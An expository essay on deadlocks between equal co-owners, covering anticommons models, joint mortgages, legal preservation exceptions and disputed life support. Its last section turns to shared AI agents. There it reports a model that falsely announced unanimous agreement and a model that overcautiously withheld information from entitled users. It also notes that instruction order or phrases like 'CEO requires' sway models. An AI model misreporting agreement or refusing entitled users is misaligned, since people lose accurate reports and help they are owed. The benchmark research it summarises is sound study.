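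Suppose each sister would gain £1,000 by closing the cottage this year. Ines thinks there is a one-in-four chance that next year she will want to reopen it and Marta will veto that, which would cost Ines £6,000. Her expected cost of £1,500 is more than the £1,000 gain, so she refuses a closure that would benefit both sisters this year.

Using the last agreed state as the baseline makes every concession harder to take back, which counts against it even though it seemed the fairest choice when Marta let the cottage to a tenant. The sisters could avoid this by agreeing to close for one year only, with weekly lettings resuming afterwards. They would have to choose what happens after the year carefully, since a bad arrangement would give one of them the kind of threat that Oregon's school boards had.

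### Two vetoes over one resource

The law professor Michael Heller gave the problem of too many vetoes its best-known name in 1998, in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*. Heller saw that many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies held rights over each shop, and any of them could prevent its use. People underuse an *anticommons* because many of them can keep others out, whereas they overuse a *commons*, such as an open fishery, because everyone may use it and nobody can keep others out.

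In 2000 the economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon built a simple model of this. Applied to the sisters, it might describe a car park on their field where every driver needs a permit from each of them. If Marta charges *p*₁ and Ines charges *p*₂, drivers use a share 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ of the car park, so it is full if parking is free and empty if the two prices add up to 1.

Marta's income is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂). Taking Ines's price as given, Marta earns most by charging (1 − *p*₂)/2, and Ines reasons the same way about Marta's price. Each is charging her best price given the other's only when both charge 1/3. Drivers then pay 2/3 in total and use 1/3 of the car park. A single owner would charge 1/2 and fill half of it.

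The sisters would earn more by acting as one owner. When either sister raises her price, some drivers leave, and she doesn't count the money the other sister loses. More veto holders make this worse. With ten, each charges 1/11, and drivers use only 1/11 of the car park.

The model also applies when either sister can admit cars without asking the other. Each then admits too many, because the extra cars lower the price both sisters receive.

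| | Share of the car park in use | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two owners, both must consent | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Two owners, either may admit cars | 2/3 | 2/9 |

The owners together earn about 11% less than a sole owner would, whether both must consent or either may act alone. Drivers much prefer the rule that lets either owner act alone. On these assumptions, co-equal owners who care only about their income have no reason to choose one rule over the other.

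Experiments suggest that people behave differently in anticommons and commons problems. In *From 'Tragedy' to 'Disaster'*, Parisi, Vanneste and colleagues compared equivalent versions of the two problems in two studies. In the first, people behaved more opportunistically when they held vetoes. In the second, the risk of underuse in the anticommons was greater than the risk of overuse in the commons. The team concluded that the anticommons may be more harmful.

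Depoorter and Vanneste (2004), in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, found that when people sell separate parts of something that is worth more whole, their opening prices tend to stick. Someone who wants to combine the parts must then pay to negotiate the prices down to what the project is worth, and may give up on a project that would have benefited everyone. With one field and one buyer, prices that are too high mean no sale at all, whereas in the car park model the owners settle on prices that are too high but drivers still use a third of the spaces.

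### Joint mortgages after a separation

Couples who buy a home in Britain usually take out a joint mortgage. Each borrower is liable for the whole debt, even after moving out, and the lender will not normally change the contract unless both agree. After a separation, either can block a switch to a cheaper interest rate or a sale, though one of them may be making all the monthly payments. As with Ines and her loan, the person who pays has the worse disagreement point.

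The fullest evidence on how people exploit a standstill comes from the charity Surviving Economic Abuse. *Locked into a mortgage, locked out of my home* (Cartwright, 2024) reports an online survey of 1,178 women in the UK who had held a joint mortgage with a partner or former partner in the previous two years. Of these, 146 (12%) said a partner or ex-partner had done at least one of eight listed behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as pressing a woman to take out the mortgage, did not involve refusing consent. Among those that were closer to a veto, 4% said someone had stopped or hindered a change that was in their interest, such as a move to a lower rate, 3% had trouble ending the mortgage after the relationship ended, and 2% said someone had blocked or delayed a sale. Women could tick several answers, so these figures can't be added together.

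The charity's best-known figure, that more than 750,000 women have experienced this abuse, comes from applying the 12% to the 6.4 million women it estimated, from another survey, held such mortgages. Allowing only for sampling error in the two surveys, the true number could be between about 600,000 and 900,000. The figure also includes women still living with the partner concerned. Cartwright's *A fairer end to relationships*, a comment on government proposals from June 2026, describes the same 750,000 as women who remain trapped with an abuser "long after separation", which the survey does not support.

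The 2024 report also does not show how often the mortgage kept women from leaving. According to the report, 78% of the 146 said the abuse had prevented them from leaving an unsafe home or a partner. But the question was whether they had felt unable to leave during or after the abuse, and some may have felt that way for other reasons.

The interviews show more clearly how one party can use a veto to harm the other. The women interviewed already belonged to the charity's network, so the interviews can't show how common such cases are. One woman, whom Cartwright calls Tina, was paying the mortgage alone when its fixed rate ended, and her former partner refused to agree to a new one. The lender moved her to a variable rate of 4.99%, which raised her payments by nearly £500 a month. The Financial Ombudsman Service could not consider her complaint without his consent. After four and a half years,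 the lender agreed a fixed rate on her signature alone, under a new process for victims of economic abuse. Her former partner then obtained a court order evicting her and later sold the house for £100,000 less than its valuation. Tina lost more than £50,000 as a result, and he presumably lost a good deal too.

Another woman, Sarah, wanted to sell the home or pay only the interest until the divorce was over. Her husband refused both. After more than two years and almost £15,000 in legal fees, a judge awarded her the house and ordered that he be removed from the mortgage. The lender would not release him because, on paper, she could not afford the loan, although she had been paying it alone for nearly four years. More than a decade after she left, she still can't sell without his permission. In a third case, described on the charity Surviving Economic Abuse's page *Supporting customers experiencing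 economic abuse*, a court had ordered a sale, but the former partner "refused to sign until I paid all the fees up front". He demanded payment for his signature, much as the sisters did for a parking permit.

Going to court, the equivalent of Ines's lawsuit to divide the field, often costs too much to be a useful threat. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner for England and Wales (2026) says many unmarried victims leave behind their homes and savings because their legal remedies are limited and expensive. She also objects to equal division as the starting point in divorce, because abuse may have left one partner with debts, lower earnings and less ability to negotiate.

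Removing the veto, so that either borrower could change the loan alone, would help Tina but expose other women to more unauthorized borrowing by their partners. In the 2024 survey, 3% of women said a partner had borrowed against the joint home without their consent or knowledge, about the same share as those who had trouble ending the mortgage.

Regulators have so far left the basic rule in place. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) concluded in December 2025 that it had no power to let one owner transfer a share of a property without the other's consent, and that further change would probably need legislation. A voluntary code on financial abuse covers about 90% of the mortgage market, according to UK Finance. But Mortgage Solutions (2026), a trade publication, reported complaints that lenders have "no consistent industry-wide approach" and still need every named borrower's agreement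 to move or refinance a loan. A minister told Parliament in April that the Treasury was exploring how abusers use joint mortgages (Parallel Parliament, *Domestic Abuse*, 2026). The Ministry of Justice's *A fairer end to relationships consultation* (2026) closed in August, and Cartwright has asked the government to use the reforms under consultation to let lenders act more flexibly until a court has divided the couple's property.

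Insurers have found it easier than lenders to act on one partner's request. Mortgage Soup's *Economic abuse* reports that one insurer, The Exeter, now splits a joint life policy into two single policies after a separation if just one partner asks. Both partners still have cover afterwards. A house can't be split this way, and a lender that releases one borrower loses someone it could have pursued for the debt.

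### Does a costly standstill help people settle?

A standstill arguably ought to be uncomfortable, because comfortable parties have no reason to settle. The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner made a related argument about contracts in 1989. They described *penalty defaults*, fallbacks that the law deliberately sets at something the parties would not want, so that the parties will spell out their own terms. Under American sales law, for example, courts will fill in a reasonable price if a contract doesn't state one, but they generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, because the parties can easily state it and a judge would have to guess.

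Ayres and Gertner were writing about people still drafting a contract, who can walk away. Equal parties in a deadlock often can't, so their argument needs to be applied to deadlocks with care. Still, the Iowa court's rule that whoever opposes destroying the embryos must pay for storage makes holding out cost money.

In Nash's formula, the pressure to settle depends on the sum of the two disagreement points, while the advantage one party gains depends on the difference between them. The less the parties have between them without a deal, the more a deal adds. When Ines's loan made the standstill £30,000 worse for her, selling added £90,000 instead of £60,000, and the split moved from 60–40 to 75–25. If the sisters had shared that £30,000 loss equally, their disagreement points would have been £15,000 and −£5,000. Selling would still have added £90,000, but the split would have stayed at 60–40.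 A court can therefore press two people to settle without favouring either, if it can make them share the losses from waiting equally.

Making a standstill more painful for both parties would not push everyone to settle. Tina believed that her former partner wanted to leave her without a secure home. If a man values the other person's distress more than his share of the money, there may be no deal worth more to the two of them than the standstill, and a more painful standstill could please him.

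Figures on how quickly people settle can't show which effect is stronger, because people who are running out of money also settle quickly. A study would have to record the terms of each settlement and compare couples whose costs of waiting differ for reasons unrelated to the merits of the dispute. Fixed-rate mortgages might provide such cases. Two couples who separate in the same month face very different costs if one has three years left on a cheap rate and the other's has just expired, and both chose those dates long before. If a costly standstill only pushes people to agree, the second couple should sell sooner but divide the money in much the same way. If it gives one partner leverage, the partner who has been paying the second couple's mortgage should come away with less, especially if the other has stopped contributing. Cartwright's published survey figures don't cover how long the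 disputes lasted or how the couples divided what was left.

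## When waiting does harm: the exceptions the law makes

Tina's lender took four and a half years to let her fix her mortgage rate without her former partner's signature. Legal systems have softened the no-change rule to prevent such losses. Some rules let one party act alone to save the shared thing, and others let one party ask a judge for permission. Still others drop the need for everyone's consent for everyday spending or once a deadlock has lasted for years.

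### Repairing the roof alone

A *preservation exception* lets one party act alone to prevent loss or decay of the shared thing. Section 744(2) of the German Civil Code allows every co-owner to take the steps necessary to preserve the thing without the others' consent, and to demand that they agree to those steps in advance. If the sisters' cottage were in Germany, Marta could repair its leaking roof over Ines's objection. She could also insist on Ines's agreement before the roofer started, which would make it harder for Ines to dispute the bill. She could not replace a sound roof with a more attractive one, because that would improve the cottage rather than preserve it.

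German law is stricter with spouses and business partners. When spouses manage marital property jointly, one may act alone to preserve it only "if delay entails risk", as LawEuro translates the rule in *Subchapter 3. Joint management of the marital property by the spouses*. The partnership rules in force since 2024 come from a government bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27635*. Section 715(3) requires all the managing partners to consent to every act unless delay would endanger the firm or its assets. Fest (2026), in *Gesellschaftsrecht im Überblick*, a lecture course on German company law, interprets this exception as allowing each partner to act alone to avert the danger.

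The wording covers delay but does not mention refusal. It clearly helps a partner who cannot reach the other in time, but it is less clear that it helps one whose partner has considered the danger and decided to accept it. Fest's partial answer is that a partner's duty of loyalty can in exceptional cases oblige them to vote a particular way. Section 715a of the code separately allows any partner to act in an emergency, even one whom the firm's contract excludes from management, but only when every managing partner is unable to take part. Two partners who are both available but disagree cannot use it.

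Article 815-2 of the French Civil Code lets any co-owner take the measures necessary to conserve the shared property, whatever the size of their share. At first, the courts allowed this only when danger was imminent. Huyghe (2006), in *Amendement N° 129*, objected that this reading put the property at risk, because regular upkeep is better than repairing damage caused by inaction. Parliament agreed, and the article now covers measures "even if they are not of an emergency nature", as French Business Law's *Article 815-2 of the French Civil Code* translates it.

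The article also lets the co-owner who acts spend any joint money they hold or, if they hold none, make the others contribute. A presentation by the Paris bar (Barreau de Paris, 2025) separates conservation spending from improvements and counts mortgage payments as conservation. In France, then, Tina could probably have claimed back part of what she paid on the joint loan, but she would still have needed her former partner or a judge to agree to a new rate.

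### Asking a judge to overrule a refusal

A sale or a new loan usually goes beyond preservation, so French law lets a co-owner veto it. But under article 815-5, a judge may authorise one co-owner to carry out an act alone if the other's refusal endangers "the common interest" (Blanc, 2025, *Proposition de loi visant à simplifier la sortie de l'indivision successorale*, a report to the French Senate).

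To endanger the common interest, a refusal must do more than disadvantage the person who asks. In a 1984 case, one heir refused to sell inherited property to pay the inheritance tax. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that this endangered the common interest because the tax authority could pursue any of the heirs, and the shared property, for the debt. The refusal therefore threatened the heir who refused as much as the others. If Ines simply needed cash and Marta preferred to keep her horses on the field, article 815-5 would probably not help Ines.

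The judge's permission covers a single act and must be obtained beforehand. According to the Notaires du Grand Paris, a court cannot use the article to approve something a co-owner has already done, so co-owners gain no advantage by acting first. Summers, who hired a third man and then sued for the wages, would have lost under this rule too.

Article 815-6 adds a faster route, under which the president of the court may authorise any urgent measure that the common interest requires. The Cour de cassation ruled in 2013 that these measures can include letting one co-owner sell the property alone. Parliament confirmed this in a law of 7 April 2026. The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à simplifier la sortie de l’indivision* (2026), adds one sentence allowing the president to authorise one co-owner to sign a sale.

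Blanc had described the change as writing the 2013 ruling into the code. That ruling required both urgency and a common interest, but the new sentence repeats neither condition. According to a commentary from the legal publisher Lextenso (2026), the sentence confirms the earlier case law, in which case both conditions still apply. According to another Lextenso note (2026), the law leaves the criteria open. If judges adopted the looser reading, a co-owner could lose the veto over a sale even when the property was in no danger, and the exception would largely replace the rule.

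### Land that nobody can sell

Urgency is a poor test for harm that builds up slowly, because the longer the heirs to an estate put up with a deadlock, the weaker the case for ending it looks. Blanc reports that families in France's overseas territories have sometimes left estates unsettled for three or four generations, so that more than fifty heirs, and occasionally more than a hundred, own one plot. The house on it may have been falling down for years. A Senate bill, *Proposition de loi visant à résoudre le fléau des désordres fonciers outre-mer* (Lurel, 2026), cites a 2018 parliamentary report which noted that urgency and danger are hard to argue for an estate that has been open for years.

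France responded in 2018 by replacing the test with a waiting period and a majority rule. Under the Journal officiel's *LOI no 2018-1244 du 27 décembre 2018* (2018), heirs who own more than half of an overseas property may sell or divide it through a notary once the estate has been open for more than ten years. The notary notifies every co-owner of the plan, including the price and at least two professional opinions of the value, and advertises it locally and online. The others then have three months to object, or four if there are at least ten co-owners or one of them lives abroad. If nobody objects, the sale binds everyone; otherwise the majority must ask a court, which allows the sale unless it would harm the others' rights excessively. The law also protects the home of a surviving spouse.

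The treatment of silence is the larger departure from ordinary law. Elsewhere in France, since 2009, owners of at least two-thirds of a property have been able to ask a court to order its sale, but a co-owner who does not reply within three months is treated as refusing, and the case goes to the judge. Overseas, the same silence counts as agreement. The two rules differ in the same way as the two translations of Papinian. When there are fifty heirs and many cannot be found, the rule on silence decides whether the property can be sold without a court.

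Lower thresholds do much less for a small group of equals.

| Number of heirs with equal shares | Ordinary sale by agreement | Needed to ask a court (since 2009) | Needed overseas (since 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 34 | 26 |

Two sisters who each own half gain nothing from either law, because one requires two-thirds and the other more than half. They depend on articles 815-5 and 815-6, or on any co-owner's right to have the property divided. Blanc says division takes 18 to 24 months in complex cases.

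Even large families have used the overseas law sparingly. Blanc describes the results as modest, though nobody has complete figures. According to an Assemblée nationale document, many notaries avoid the procedure because it adds to their work of tracing heirs who have moved away. Corsica's 2017 law had the opposite problem. It let two-thirds of the owners sell without a court but laid down hardly any procedure, and the island's notaries never used it. The body that reconstructs Corsican land titles blamed the lack of formalities, which left co-owners poorly protected. The April 2026 law therefore added steps similar to those in the overseas law, with notice through a notary, three months to object and referral to a court if anyone does.

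In 2024, Parliament extended the overseas law until the end of 2038. Lurel's bill, from March 2026, would cut the ten-year wait to five and treat urgency and danger as proved overseas whenever an estate has been open for more than five years, so a long deadlock would count as a reason to end it.

### A freeze with room for groceries

In a divorce, the law deliberately imposes a standstill and then has to keep it from doing damage. Section 2040 of California's Family Code requires every divorce summons to carry automatic orders. Neither spouse may sell, give away, borrow against or hide any property without the other's written consent or a court order. Neither may cancel the family's insurance or take the children out of the state. The orders bind the spouse who files as soon as the court issues the summons, and the other spouse when served with it.

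The ban on dealing with property exempts transactions "in the usual course of business or for the necessities of life". Each spouse must give the other five business days' notice of any extraordinary spending and must account to the court for it. Either spouse may also use the couple's money to pay a divorce lawyer reasonable fees, so a spouse with no separate savings can still hire one.

The order is addressed to the spouses, not their bank, so it is gentler than the freeze RBS put on Mr D's account. A Californian couple can keep buying food and paying the mortgage from the same account, but a dishonest spouse can still empty it and face the judge afterwards.

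A spouse may learn the limits of the exemption only after breaching the order. In *Marriage of McTiernan and Dubrow* (2005), the film director John McTiernan had sold shares during his divorce without his wife's consent, and he argued that this was in the usual course of business. The appeal court read the phrase as covering the normal running of a trade or business. McTiernan's business was directing films, so the sales breached the order. Like the North Carolina judges in the grocery case, the court used the usual course as a baseline, but it considered the person's own business rather than what investors generally do.

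### When parents disagree about a child

In all these cases, the people who suffer from a deadlock caused it or at least took part in it, while a disagreement between parents leaves a child with no vote waiting.

In English law, section 2(7) of the Children Act 1989 lets each person with parental responsibility act alone, except where a statute requires more than one consent. So a mother can take her son to the dentist without asking his father. Judges then added exceptions. In 1994 the Court of Appeal held that a father should have consulted the mother before sending their son to boarding school. In 1999 it said that for a small group of important decisions, such as circumcision or a change of surname, a parent needs the other's agreement or the court's approval. In 2003 it added immunisation to the group, in a case about two girls whose mothers opposed it and whose fathers wanted it.

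If parents disagree about a new school, either can ask the court for a specific issue order, which decides the question, or a prohibited steps order, which stops the other from making the move. Until the court decides, the child normally stays where she is. The Act presumes that delay harms a child, and it also requires judges to consider the likely effect of any change in her circumstances. These instructions can conflict, since a quick decision may be the one that moves her. Private cases about children in England and Wales took about 40 weeks on average to reach a final order in 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice's family court statistics. Courts can hear urgent questions sooner, but a parent who applies in June about a school place for September may well still be waiting when term starts. By the following spring, the child may have friends at the old school, which strengthens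 the argument for leaving her there.

Vaccination shows the harm of waiting more clearly, because judges nearly always approve it. *Re H* (2020) concerned a baby in the care of a London council whose parents objected to his routine vaccinations. The Court of Appeal held that the council could have him vaccinated without first going to the High Court. Lady Justice King wrote that the medical evidence clearly favoured following the official schedule unless there was a reason not to in a particular child's case, and that routine vaccination was not a "serious" or "grave" matter that a court had to approve.

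The case was about a council's powers, so it did not settle what one separated parent may do against the other's wishes. Later that year Mr Justice MacDonald decided such a dispute in *M v H*. A father wanted his children, aged six and four, to have the vaccines on the NHS schedule, and their mother refused. The judge ordered the vaccinations and said he found it hard to imagine deciding another case differently, unless there were new scientific doubts about a vaccine or a medical reason not to give it to the particular child.

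Yet official guidance still tells vaccinators not to go ahead when one parent objects, unless the parents come to agree or a court approves. Suppose a child is due her first measles vaccine at twelve months, her mother objects, and her father applies to the court that week. If the case takes the average 40 weeks, she will be about 21 months old when she is vaccinated. If she catches measles before then, the court's order will come too late to help her. If the result is so predictable, the veto gives the mother no real choice over the vaccine, only a delay of most of a year.

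*Re H* also weakens the reason for the veto, since the 1999 list was for grave decisions and the court has now said that routine vaccination is not one. English judges could let the parent who follows the schedule act alone and require the parent who objects to apply to the court. Delay would then work against the objecting parent instead of the one who wants the vaccination, but the same parent would win in court. The best argument against this change is that a parent with a sound medical objection might not reach a judge before the appointment.

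Under section 1628 of the German Civil Code, a judge can instead give one parent the power to decide a disputed matter, without ruling on the matter itself. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice approved letting a father decide on his daughter's vaccinations. He wanted to follow the recommendations of the national vaccine committee, while the mother feared side effects. His power to decide also covers later doses, so the parents need not return to court for each one.

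### Relatives who split evenly over life support

In a hospital, the fallback is treatment. When a patient on a ventilator cannot speak for himself and nobody has authority to stop the machine, doctors keep it running. If relatives of equal rank disagree about whether to continue, treatment goes on until somebody else decides.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states to adopt, has dealt with such splits twice. Its Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993 ranks a patient's relatives in classes, with adult children first, then parents, then brothers and sisters. If members of a class disagree, the doctor must follow the majority of those who have made their views known. If they are evenly divided, the whole class and everyone ranked below it lose authority over the decision, so a patient's sister cannot break a tie between the patient's children. Unless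 the relatives reach some agreement, a court usually decides or appoints a guardian who can.

The 2023 version keeps majority rule, but when there is a tie, the doctor must now make a reasonable effort to reach members of the class who have not yet given a view, and then follow the majority. If the class is still evenly divided, the state's other laws on treating patients who lack capacity apply.

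Suppose a widower has five adult children. Two want to stop the ventilator, two want to continue, and the fifth is travelling and has said nothing. Under the 1993 act, the children may lose their authority because of the tie before the fifth hears the news. Under the 2023 act, the doctor has to try to telephone the fifth, whose view would make it three to two. The newer act therefore allows for the possibility that a tie is due to missing information. This doesn't help a family with only two children who have both spoken and disagree. In that case both acts take the decision away from the children or pass it on, and the ventilator runs in the meantime.

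Under the hold-or-act test this is a strong case for waiting at first, because nobody can reverse a death. But if the patient would have refused the treatment, waiting harms him by prolonging something he did not want, and a guardianship case can take many weeks. Both acts direct relatives to follow the patient's own instructions and known wishes where they can, so the useful evidence is what he said or signed, which a judge can weigh without preferring one child to another.

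The baseline also depends partly on chance. Paramedics often put a patient on a ventilator before any relative arrives, because the law presumes consent in an emergency. From then on, the child who wants no machines is asking for a change, whereas an hour earlier it would have been the child who wants the ventilator. Some doctors deal with this by proposing a time-limited trial, in which everyone agrees to continue treatment for, say, five days and to stop if the patient has not improved by then. Continuing after that without improvement would require a new decision. The relatives have to agree to the trial before their positions harden, since two children who already disagree about the ventilator are likely to disagree about the trial too.

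### Does every exception start a new quarrel?

A critic can point out that each of these devices gives the parties something else to fight about. Marta and Ines now argue about whether the roof repair is "necessary" instead of whether to do it. French case law has plenty of examples. In one, an appeal court threw out a lawsuit by two co-owners because they could not show that they held two-thirds of the property. The Cour de cassation (2015) quashed that part of the ruling because the suit was meant to preserve all the co-owners' rights and any one of them could have brought it alone.

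In another, longer dispute, a court had ordered a farming company to replant some jointly owned plots, with a penalty that grew for as long as the company failed to comply. In January 2017 one co-owner asked a judge to set the amount due. The appeal court ruled that he could not do this alone, and he argued before the Cour de cassation (2020) that collecting the penalty was an act of preservation. When the judges took up the question in May 2020, more than three years after his request, they were still dealing with who may ask for the money.

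The objection is right that exceptions cause quarrels, but it assumes there would be fewer without them. Without article 815-2, the farmland owner could not have acted alone, and his remaining remedy would have been a lawsuit to divide the property. Quarrels over an exception are also often easier to settle, because a surveyor can judge whether a cottage's roof will leak this winter but no expert can judge whether the two sisters who own it should keep it.

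What happens to the roof while the sisters argue matters more. A preservation exception lets Marta repair it now and argue later, so Ines risks at most a share of an unnecessary £600 bill. Requiring the court's permission makes Marta wait, which is sensible for a sale because a sale to a stranger is very hard to reverse. French law separates the two kinds of act in much the same way as the hold-or-act test would. One owner acting alone can repair the house but needs a judge's permission to sell it.

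An exception that lets people act first invites exaggeration, but the risk of not being repaid is a reasonable check on it. Marta normally pays the roofer herself and can recover Ines's share only if the work counts as preservation. If she called a new kitchen an emergency, she would have to pay for all of it. This check is hardest on a co-owner with no savings, so the French rule about joint funds and forced contributions matters.

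Dates and percentages cause fewer arguments than words like "necessary" or "urgent" because it is easy to check, for example, whether an estate has been open for ten years. But a ten-year rule treats a collapsing house the same as a sound one, and a leaking roof could go unrepaired for the whole ten years. Lurel's proposal would combine the two approaches by keeping the judge but treating the passage of time as proof of urgency.

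None of this works when the parties disagree about what preservation means. The child who wants the ventilator on would say that it preserves their father. The other would say that it preserves only his body, against everything he asked for, and that stopping it respects him. A rule allowing either of them to act alone to protect the patient would let whichever one reached the doctor first decide.

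## How AI agents now handle users of equal standing who conflict

A doctor can see that two people disagree about a patient's ventilator and can ask whether both are the patient's children. Software that several people share often has less information. It receives typed messages one after another and may treat messages from two people much as it would treat two messages from one person.

A *principal* is a person whose instructions an agent should follow, and a *shared AI agent* acts for several principals at once. These agents run on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can also send emails, edit files or change a calendar.

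People now meet shared agents mostly at work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells one for the messaging service Slack. By default, anyone in a customer's Slack workspace can give it a task in a channel, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag*, though the customer can restrict this. ITPro's *Meet Claude Tag, Anthropic’s new AI teammate that works in Slack* reports that each channel has a single agent, whose work everyone can see, and that one person can take over a conversation where another left it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also offers agents for Slack. Since a 2026 update, they can answer relevant follow-up messages in a thread once someone has mentioned them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*.

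Shared agents for friends and families have done less well. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes a feature that let several people talk to ChatGPT together, with the model deciding when to reply. Each reply counted towards the usage limit of the person it answered. According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI is now closing the feature, and nobody has been able to start or join a new group chat since 9 July 2026. In many homes, the nearest thing to a shared agent is a smart speaker that takes requests from anyone nearby.

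Suppose two sisters, Marta and Ines, let an agent run the booking calendar for their cottage. On Monday Marta tells it to open August to visitors, and on Tuesday Ines tells it to keep August closed. The sisters have equal authority and are deadlocked, and the agent has to decide what to do about August, even if it decides to do nothing.

### Rules written with one user in mind

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are OpenAI's fixed rules, its system messages, instructions from the developer who built the product, instructions from users, and default guidelines. A higher level overrides a lower one. Within a level, a later message replaces an earlier one that contradicts it.

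If the agent applied this rule to the sisters, Ines would win on Tuesday, and Marta could win August back on Wednesday by repeating herself. The rule makes sense for one person, who is entitled to change their mind, and OpenAI's explanation of it concerns a user who may be changing the subject or asking a follow-up question. When the second message comes from someone else with the same authority, the rule lets one equal party overrule the other. In the disputes over baselines, a party could gain by acting first, whereas here each sister gains by writing last. Acting first can help here too, because a visitor who booked on Monday night will still expect to come.

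OpenAI uses a different fallback when its own highest rules conflict, saying the model should "default to inaction". That is close to the no-change rule, and it suits those rules because most of them are prohibitions, which a model that does nothing usually won't break. Anthropic reasons similarly in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, noting that Claude can respect all of its absolute prohibitions at once because it can always refuse.

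Conflicting users seldom both tell an agent not to do something. Marta wants August open and Ines wants it closed, so an agent that leaves the calendar alone satisfies whichever sister likes its current state. Anthropic's constitution also warns that refusing is not automatically safe in other respects, because an unhelpful answer has real downsides.

Claude's constitution allows for several users. If the business that deploys Claude explains how much authority each user has, Claude should generally act on that. For example, one user may be in charge of a project's design while another controls its resources. Dividing authority this way settles disputes between colleagues with different jobs, but not between two people with the same authority over the same thing.

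Another part of the Model Spec could favour the sister who speaks first. Before a multi-step task, the assistant should agree with the user on what it may do and spend. It must then keep to those limits unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. If Marta set up the booking task, the agent might treat Ines's message as a change to those limits, which only Marta could approve. So Ines overrules her sister if her message counts as a new instruction, but has no say if it counts as a change to an agreed task.

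The Spec's general advice on caution is more useful to them. When an agent is unsure what people want, OpenAI tells it to prefer steps it can reverse and to ask before taking steps with serious consequences. Marking August as unavailable is easy to undo, unlike accepting a family's deposit and cancelling their booking in July. But this advice is meant to help an agent work out what its user wants, and here the agent already knows what both users want.

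OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since that version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenage users, false premises and clarity about what the models can do, and neither lists a change to the rule about later messages. The Spec's rules are targets, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so one has to test what they do.

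### How two people's words reach one model

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests 26 models and explains why they might find several users difficult. Developers train models mostly on conversations with one user. Chat software also labels each message with a role, such as developer, user or tool, but none of the interfaces in the study had separate roles for different users. The researchers therefore put everyone's requests into the single user role with a name in front of each, as an ordinary app might. A model that receives "Marta: open August" and "Ines: keep August closed" this way can tell the sisters apart only by reading the text.

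The researchers describe the agent's job as choosing the action *a* that makes a weighted sum as large as possible:

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + …

Here *U*₁(*a*) is how good the action is for the first user and *w*₁ is how much that user counts. The formula helps when one user counts for more or cares more. When the weights are equal and the users have opposite, equally strong wishes, it produces a tie, as with Kenneth May's voters. If opening August is worth +1 to Marta and −1 to Ines, and closing it is worth the reverse, both actions add up to zero.

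The benchmark Muses-Bench mostly leaves out conflicts between users of equal standing. In its test of conflicting instructions, each user has an authority level from 1 to 10. If a chief executive orders a halt to new model development and an engineer asks to continue, for example, the correct response is to follow the chief executive. The test compares a model's accuracy on compatible requests with its accuracy on conflicting ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, fell from 86% to 62%. Accuracy fell less for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

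These results show that conflict makes the work harder even when there is a correct answer. They don't show what a model does when equals disagree, because one user in each conflict outranks the other. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the ranking as advice. They think authority should come from explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest an agent's decisions.

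The benchmark's meeting task does weight its users equally. The agent has to ask several people when they are free and find a time that suits everyone who must attend. GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, at 80.1%, compared with 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates generally fell when people revealed their availability bit by bit, and they also fell as groups grew.

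The meeting task is mainly a problem of gathering information, because the participants have no real quarrel over which day to meet. But one of the failures matters a good deal for equal parties. Llama-3-70B, an older open model, announced that everyone had agreed although one participant had explicitly said the time did not work. An agent that did this with the cottage would report Ines's veto as consent, and Marta might book the visitors in good faith.

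Another task involved confidential information, and models could fail it by being too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping restricted information from people who had no right to it, but only 60.4 for helping people who did. Banks make a similar mistake when they freeze a joint account and tell the customers too little about the freeze.

### First line or last message

If an agent has no rule for choosing between users of equal standing, the order of their instructions may decide. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava measured the effect of order in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). They used 1,080 small tasks, which AI agents wrote and the researchers reviewed. Each task had up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the names in a file. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied where each instruction appeared. Ordinary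 code, rather than an AI judge, checked which instruction each reply followed. They tested 14 open models, most both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, and collected almost 1.9 million replies.

When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, the first won between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When they arrived in separate messages, the first won 23% to 63% of the time, and the later one won more often in 16 of the 26 model settings.

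The way a booking app passes messages to the model could decide which sister's instruction wins, without either of them noticing. Suppose one app collects the night's messages and sends them in a single block, while another sends each message as it arrives. Marta's Monday instruction would probably win with the first app, while Ines's Tuesday instruction might win with the second, although with some models it would be close to an even chance. This difference could arise even if neither app's designer had thought about equal owners.

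The study never had two human users disagree. Its conflicting instructions came from the system's operator, a settings file, one user, a software tool's output and a note saved from an earlier session. The comparison between one message and two used the user's line and the saved note. This is fairly close to having two users, since both reached the model in the user role, but a model might reasonably treat an old note as out of date. The study also tested only models that anyone can download, 14 in all, and the commercial models behind the Slack agents may behave differently.

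Wording can matter as much as order. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than placing an instruction in the system message did. A shared agent might similarly favor a co-owner who writes more commandingly or mentions a lawyer.

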